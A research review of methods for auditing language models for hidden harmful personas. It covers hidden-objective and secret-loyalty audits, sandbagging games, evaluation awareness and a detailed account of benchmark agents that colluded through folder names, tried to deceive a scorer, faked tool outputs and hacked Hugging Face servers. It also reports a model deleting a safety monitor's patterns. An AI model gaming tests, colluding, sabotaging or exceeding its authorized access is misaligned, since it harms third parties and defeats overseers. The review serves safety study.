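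These results show that pretrained and post-trained models associate similar wording with similar descriptions of a speaker. Amram takes them as evidence for the persona selection model, which predicts that a chatbot's traits already exist in the pretrained model. But the association need not involve a character, because a system prompt might shift a model's choice of words in a way that any good model of English could detect.

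In a harder test, Amram had the models identify which of six hidden prompts had produced a set of answers. The base model chose correctly 50% of the time from ten answers and 56% from thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. The prompted classifiers stayed at chance because they usually favoured "no hidden prompt". Amram had to leave out one obvious candidate, a plain description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model would have chosen it every time. The base model gives that description the highest likelihood for any text that a post-trained assistant writes.

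The scores also exaggerate the evidence. When secret harm is compared with secret friend, each unit of score represents only about 0.3 of a unit of real evidence, so the totals in the worked example amount to odds of less than 2 to 1 instead of more than 6 to 1. When secret harm is compared with no prompt, each unit represents about 0.19, and totals over thirty answers are also biased towards harm. In that comparison, a raw total of about 11 corresponds to even odds, though taken literally it would mean odds of tens of thousands to 1 for the harmful prompt. Ville's limit on how often evidence misleads applies to true likelihood ratios, so it does not cover these scores.

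An auditor can correct most of this error by giving the audited model each suspected prompt in turn and scoring the results. Corrections taken from another model or another pair of prompts don't work reliably. Even the right correction depends on the assumption that a model prompted to play a persona writes like one that learned it in training. Amram tested only prompted aims, so the results don't show whether the correction works for aims learned in training, the case that matters most to auditors.

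### Audits of models with trained-in aims

Other researchers have trained hidden aims into models and then looked for them, mostly by asking the models questions. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues had blinded teams with different kinds of access investigate a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

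Sheshadri and colleagues wanted results from more than one model, so they made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These ranged from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. (An Anthropic post, *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports a comparable result from an earlier agent, which found seven of ten implanted behaviours.)

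The success rate depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring hidden persona would resemble. These rates are also generous, because a run could succeed even if nine of the investigator's ten guesses were wrong, and because every target had a hidden behaviour to find, so the rates do not measure false alarms.

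One of the 14 behaviours works like a triggered persona, because the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. But when a tool made the model write the *user's* messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. Auditors can therefore learn a trigger from the model's outputs instead of guessing it, though this may depend on the trigger having appeared in the training conversations.

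Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, made a triggered persona that was much harder to find. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 to encourage violence or sabotage when a user with extreme views wanted to help a particular politician. They also trained the models to refuse in similar conversations where the user wasn't extreme or supported someone else. The models showed the harmful behavior in about 70% of conversations that met both conditions, and in at most 2.5% of those that missed one.

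Lamerton and Roger then used five output-only techniques, such as asking directly or writing the start of the model's reply, and varied how much the auditor knew in advance. The table gives the share of 150 replies that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
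| Also the kind of user that activates the loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The same techniques gave 0% at every level on untrained versions of the models, so the fourth row is more encouraging than it looks. An auditor who collects 150 replies from the 7B model gets five that reveal the loyalty and would get none from a clean model. But Lamerton and Roger checked the replies by hand against the true loyalty, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Models under pressure often invent secret objectives, and 35 of the 106 replies that an automated judge flagged were false positives.

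False alarms were a bigger problem in longer automated conversations. When the auditing agent knew everything and played an angry supporter of the politician, the trained models showed the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations, while the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking replies in 70%. A small model that goes along with extreme users can therefore look more loyal than one trained to be loyal.

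The training also penalised departures from the original model on ordinary chat, so the two models behave almost identically there. For the 7B model, the remaining difference is about 0.004 nats (natural-log units) of evidence per token. At that rate, someone who could calculate exact probabilities under both models would need about a thousand tokens to tell them apart at odds of 100 to 1. But a real auditor usually has no version without the persona to compare against, and harmless fine-tuning would also leave a difference.

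In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, looking at the training data was more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning sampled training conversations were. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven it rated most concerning were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three it rated most concerning was poisoned. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers could write subtler data. A persona that arises by accident might leave no suspicious examples.

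### Audits that include harmless models

An audit must include well-behaved models to measure how often it wrongly accuses them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included them in a test of whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might mislead an auditor. A second team had 160 person-hours to classify the models without training them further. It classified one correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models.

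Output-only methods had mostly worked in a trial game with simpler models. They failed in the final game because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a genuinely weaker model, in some cases matching its probabilities for each token as well as its answers. Such imitation also pushes the likelihood ratio for the wording towards 1, which would defeat the kind of evidence Amram used.

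The auditors did better when they could train the models, though they still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging without first trying to detect it.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had much more success with an easier problem. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to evade an audit, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to examine the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. In one incriminating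 case, someone asked a saboteur to repair a crashing safety monitor, and the model deleted the monitor's lists of patterns for spotting deception.

The automated agent alone caught only one of the three. It had flagged the bad conversations individually, but they disappeared in summaries and averages over thousands of others. Averaging dilutes an explicit statement of a plan to sabotage, whereas under Bayes' rule one such statement should multiply the odds of a hidden persona by a large factor, however many ordinary conversations surround it.

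### Outputs against internal activity

Imitation can make outputs uninformative, so evidence from inside the network may work better, but studies that tried both found mixed results. Lamerton and Roger report that in the 2025 audit of the reward-exploiting model, direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, while methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover it.

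Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence on many more models, and the best output-only tools outperformed the internal ones. On models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly less successful than with chat alone. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, reduced overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they didn't have.

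The investigator caused part of the trouble by misusing good evidence. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, the same tool pointed to AI regulation, and the investigator succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one. With an output-only tool, it succeeded in 15 on the same model. These comparisons measure how well one fairly small model uses each tool, so a better investigator could change the ranking.

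Taylor and colleagues found internal evidence more promising. They used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged deception by one sandbagging model on many tests, and did considerably better than methods based on outputs. The probes also gave false alarms on harmless models with odd habits, and the auditors found the results hard to interpret. Several other internal methods looked useful afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging.

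None of these experiments tested internal evidence on two systems with identical outputs, because every planted persona behaved differently in some situations and the researchers knew which ones.

### Exclusion and identification

How much should a clean audit raise confidence in a model? If an audit catches a share $h$ of models with a hidden aim and wrongly flags a share $f$ of clean ones, passing it has a likelihood ratio of

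$$\frac{1-f}{1-h}$$

in favour of the clean model. Take the best success rate in *AuditBench*, 58%, and generously assume no false alarms. The ratio is then about 2.4, enough to raise an 80% probability of good behaviour to about 90%. With the 22.2% success rate for the hardest models, the probability rises only to about 84%. For the narrow loyalty, when the auditor doesn't know the politician, it stays close to 80%. A second audit of the same kind adds less than the first if it tends to miss the same models.

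None of these experiments positively identified a well-behaved persona. At best, they made particular alternatives less likely. Treutlein and colleagues came closest, since their auditor correctly labelled two models as harmless. But the auditor was more than 97% confident when it identified saboteurs, whereas for the harmless models it said only that the chance of sabotage was below 50%. These models had shown some suspicious behaviour that the auditor couldn't explain in two hours. The label "harmless" also meant only that nobody had trained the model to sabotage, not that it would behave well in every situation.

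The same limit is clearer in Amram's method. One of its candidates was "no hidden prompt", but a chatbot without a hidden prompt can still be harmful. Amram had to exclude the description closest to a well-behaved persona because it was also the best fit for the secretly harmful chatbot's text. A test that included it would have classified every chatbot as well-behaved. The six-way test also always returns one of its six candidates, so it would assign a chatbot with a seventh aim to whichever description fit best.

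Excluding alternatives one at a time also requires many tests. Lamerton and Roger suggest checking every plausible combination of a beneficiary and an activating condition, with perhaps 20 test conversations for each. Testing a hundred politicians under a hundred conditions would take 200,000 conversations. If none of them revealed a loyalty, the auditor would have good evidence against those 10,000 possible loyalties but almost none against a loyalty to a company.

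## What the behaviour of deployed systems shows

Auditors have limited time, but people keep using a deployed chatbot, and each conversation adds to the record of its behaviour. Nardo's main evidence for a one-way collapse came from such conversations.

### The Sydney transcripts

In February 2023 Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney, to some users, and transcripts in which it turned rude or hostile soon spread online. Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* points to a list of them and observes that in these conversations Bing went from polite to hostile but never back, as you would expect if the harmful persona were an absorbing state. In Nardo's example, a user asks when the film *Avatar* is showing and the conversation turns into a quarrel.

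A commenter replied that Bing sometimes did return to behaving well after turning hostile. It would say it didn't know how to discuss the topic and suggest a search on bing.com, and the user would then have to coax it before it turned hostile again. The commenter added that the user in the *Avatar* conversation never tried to steer Bing back.

People also choose which transcripts to post. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bing turned hostile in 1,000 conversations and became polite again in half of them. If users posted one in 20 of the conversations that stayed hostile and one in 500 of those that recovered, the public would see 25 transcripts that stayed hostile and one that recovered. Readers would conclude that Bing almost never became polite again after turning hostile.

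The observation doesn't fit Nardo's theory very well either. A harmful persona that can imitate a polite one should still have been polite now and then after the collapse, and a polite reply wouldn't show that the well-behaved persona had returned. A more ordinary explanation for the unbroken hostility is that the user was still arguing and the model continued the argument.

A fair test would have started from a random sample of all Bing conversations, with a rule fixed in advance for what counts as hostile. After each hostile reply, the researchers would have picked the next user message at random, perhaps an apology, another provocation or a request for a recipe, and followed the conversation for a set number of turns. They would also have sent the same messages after polite replies, for comparison. To claim with 95% confidence that Bing recovered less than 1% of the time, they would have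 needed about 300 hostile conversations with no recoveries.

### How much a clean record rules out

The figure of 300 comes from a rule that applies equally to good records. If a system does harm at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no harm in $N$ independent interactions is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

Any higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, so $3/N$ is the 95% upper limit.

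| Clean interactions | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Bad acts this allows in a billion interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

A million interactions without a bad act is an excellent record for one customer, but it is compatible with a rate of three bad acts per million, which would produce 3,000 at a company that handles a billion interactions.

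The real limit is also higher than this if the interactions are not independent, because $N$ counts only independent ones. If the million interactions are messages from 50,000 conversations, and the system behaves either well or badly throughout each conversation, then $N$ is 50,000 and the limit is 20 times higher. The limit also assumes that every bad act is detected. If a monitor catches only one in ten, a million independent interactions without an alarm are consistent with up to 30,000 bad acts per billion interactions.

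The rule of three covers only the kind of interaction that has already taken place. If one interaction in 10,000 contains a trigger, a million clean interactions include only about 100 with the trigger, so the system could still do harm in up to 3% of interactions that contain it.

### When the record comes from tests

Before release, nearly all of a system's record comes from tests, and models can often recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell evaluation transcripts from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. If the model's scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.83 means guessing correctly about 75% of the time. A system that acted on guesses this accurate could do something 50 percentage points more often in use than in tests.

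There is some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. Anthropic reported in the model's system card (2025) that it remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, and generally behaved unusually well after doing so. It may have suspected a test in other conversations without saying so. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

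A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly distort its test record. If a model recognised 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, but did harm in 1% of the rest, testers would measure a harm rate of 0.1%. In real use, the rate would be 1% if the model never mistook a user for a tester. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

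The best-documented recent case of serious misbehaviour happened in a test that the systems had identified as a test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark tests agents, which are copies of a model that work through many steps with software tools. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

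Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and found that they could leave messages for one another as folder names in Artifactory, the store from which they downloaded software packages.

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and over 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail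 any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, but OpenAI wasn't running one, so they could have just submitted the flags.

The agents' search for clues led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers by uploading a malicious dataset. About 700 agents joined in. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

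METR judged that the agents acted mainly to understand the scorer. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, this was the primary purpose of about 60, while about 30 acted mainly to get task solutions or other agents' transcripts. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents' purposes, METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

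### Four explanations

The agents' pursuit of a passing score explains much of their behaviour. Unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solvable one. But the agents did not keep to the assigned task. The instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended vulnerability, and they knew they were breaking those instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

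Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others, which a wish for a good score doesn't explain. Several agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail, to learn something useful to the group. Many of them thought they had little to lose, since they had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. But the messages also had an effect. One agent hesitated to throw away its remaining budget, was told its sacrifice would "save hundreds", and apparently decided to go ahead.

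The change in context is therefore a second explanation. It was more abrupt than the gradual drift measured in long emotional conversations, because an agent that opened the board suddenly had hundreds of messages from others like itself, nearly all about cheating. On the persona account, those messages are strong evidence about what kind of character is speaking. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined the attack. One justified joining to itself with the words "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

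Peer messages can't have started the misbehaviour, because the agent that set up the main board was probing Artifactory for leaks before it had read any. Their effect on the later agents is hard to measure, because the board gave those agents both encouragement and a working method of attack, and a lone agent given only the method might have used it too.

A third explanation, and the only one with experimental evidence, is that the agents ran under different operating conditions. They had a light, generic system prompt and lacked the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the production system prompt and the software that surrounds the model in OpenAI's coding product could cut the rate of these attacks by more than 99%.

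If a million clean interactions under the production prompt put an upper limit of three in a million on the rate of some harmful act, a factor of 100 could raise that limit to 300 in a million, or about one in 3,300, under the lighter prompt. OpenAI measured the factor for one kind of act on one benchmark, so this is only an illustration. Still, because the prompt affects behaviour, a record collected under one prompt should not be applied to another without a new test.

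Most of the evidence counts against the remaining explanation, that a hidden persona wanted to do harm and had been waiting for a chance. Such a persona should behave well when it recognises a test, but these agents misbehaved in one. They also wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool outputs, all of which were small trials. Where the agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, the reason they gave was to fool the automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of any wish to evade people. One agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering.

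METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler tampering or that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled the investigators. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered doing so.

Taken literally, though, the definition of a hidden harmful persona fits whatever persona these agents had. It covers both a schemer waiting for an opportunity and a diligent worker who breaks rules when a job turns out to be impossible. The evidence from July favours the worker. That doesn't lessen the harm to Hugging Face, but it suggests that removing impossible tasks from a benchmark could help prevent a repeat.

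### Whether there was a good record to begin with

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI had trained the model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents, and that only a few employees used it. The model therefore never had a long public record.

Its private record also contained problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's staff noticed in late May that some models under test had found a security flaw and were using it to get online. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

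OpenAI later searched millions of older transcripts and found similar behaviour during training. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a test website that offered no way to set the time. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time directly. Training rewarded it for completing the task. Such probing became more common over the course of one of the training runs behind the research model.

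In this example, the reward accidentally favoured misbehaviour in a recognisable kind of situation, when the expected tools were missing or broken. A model trained this way can behave well whenever its tools work. OpenAI's evidence is a trend within a training run, without a comparison run in which the shortcuts went unrewarded, so it doesn't prove that the rewards caused the rise.

The episode also shows why the $3/N$ limit depends on detecting failures. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work, not on research runs like these, so before July a lack of alarms from the research runs was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

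### The model that people were already using

GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for the other 5% of the agents, comes closer to having an established record because it was also available to the public. The 5% doesn't show that it behaved better than the research model, since that depends on how many agents ran on each.

The four explanations also apply to the public model, but changed conditions deserve more weight here. In the evaluation, the model had no hacking filters, a lighter prompt, sometimes far more time to reason than customers can buy, and a message board used by other agents taking part in the attack. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. The public model's ordinary conversations contained nothing like this combination, so a good record in them is compatible with joining the attack.

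One bad act rules out a rate of zero under the conditions in which it happened. If it is the only one in $N$ independent interactions, the 95% upper limit on the rate rises only from $3/N$ with no bad acts to about $4.7/N$. But the 700 agents in the attack were recruiting one another, so they are closer to a single event than to 700 independent lapses, and would be a poor basis for estimating how often a lone agent does such a thing.

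Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. If models from three companies do this in similar tests, something about the tests or common training methods explains it better than one unusual persona does.

This evidence doesn't reveal which persona was writing before an agent started cheating. The same persona may have been present throughout and met a situation it handles badly, or the model's predictions may have shifted from one persona to another as the context changed. These two descriptions can give every transcript the same probability, because the same predictor can be split into personas in more than one way. There is an answer, however, to whether the same model would have cheated if given an impossible task in May.

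Before the attack was fully explained, METR had published a list of questions that an investigation should settle. According to The Decoder's summary, they include whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR's own investigation covered neither question, but OpenAI has published its findings on the training runs. Finding out whether the agents would have gone further requires experiments on the research model itself that change one condition at a time, for example by giving it a solvable task, an empty message board or the production prompt. Nobody could run these experiments during METR's investigation, because OpenAI had encrypted the model after the attack and barred its own researchers from using it.
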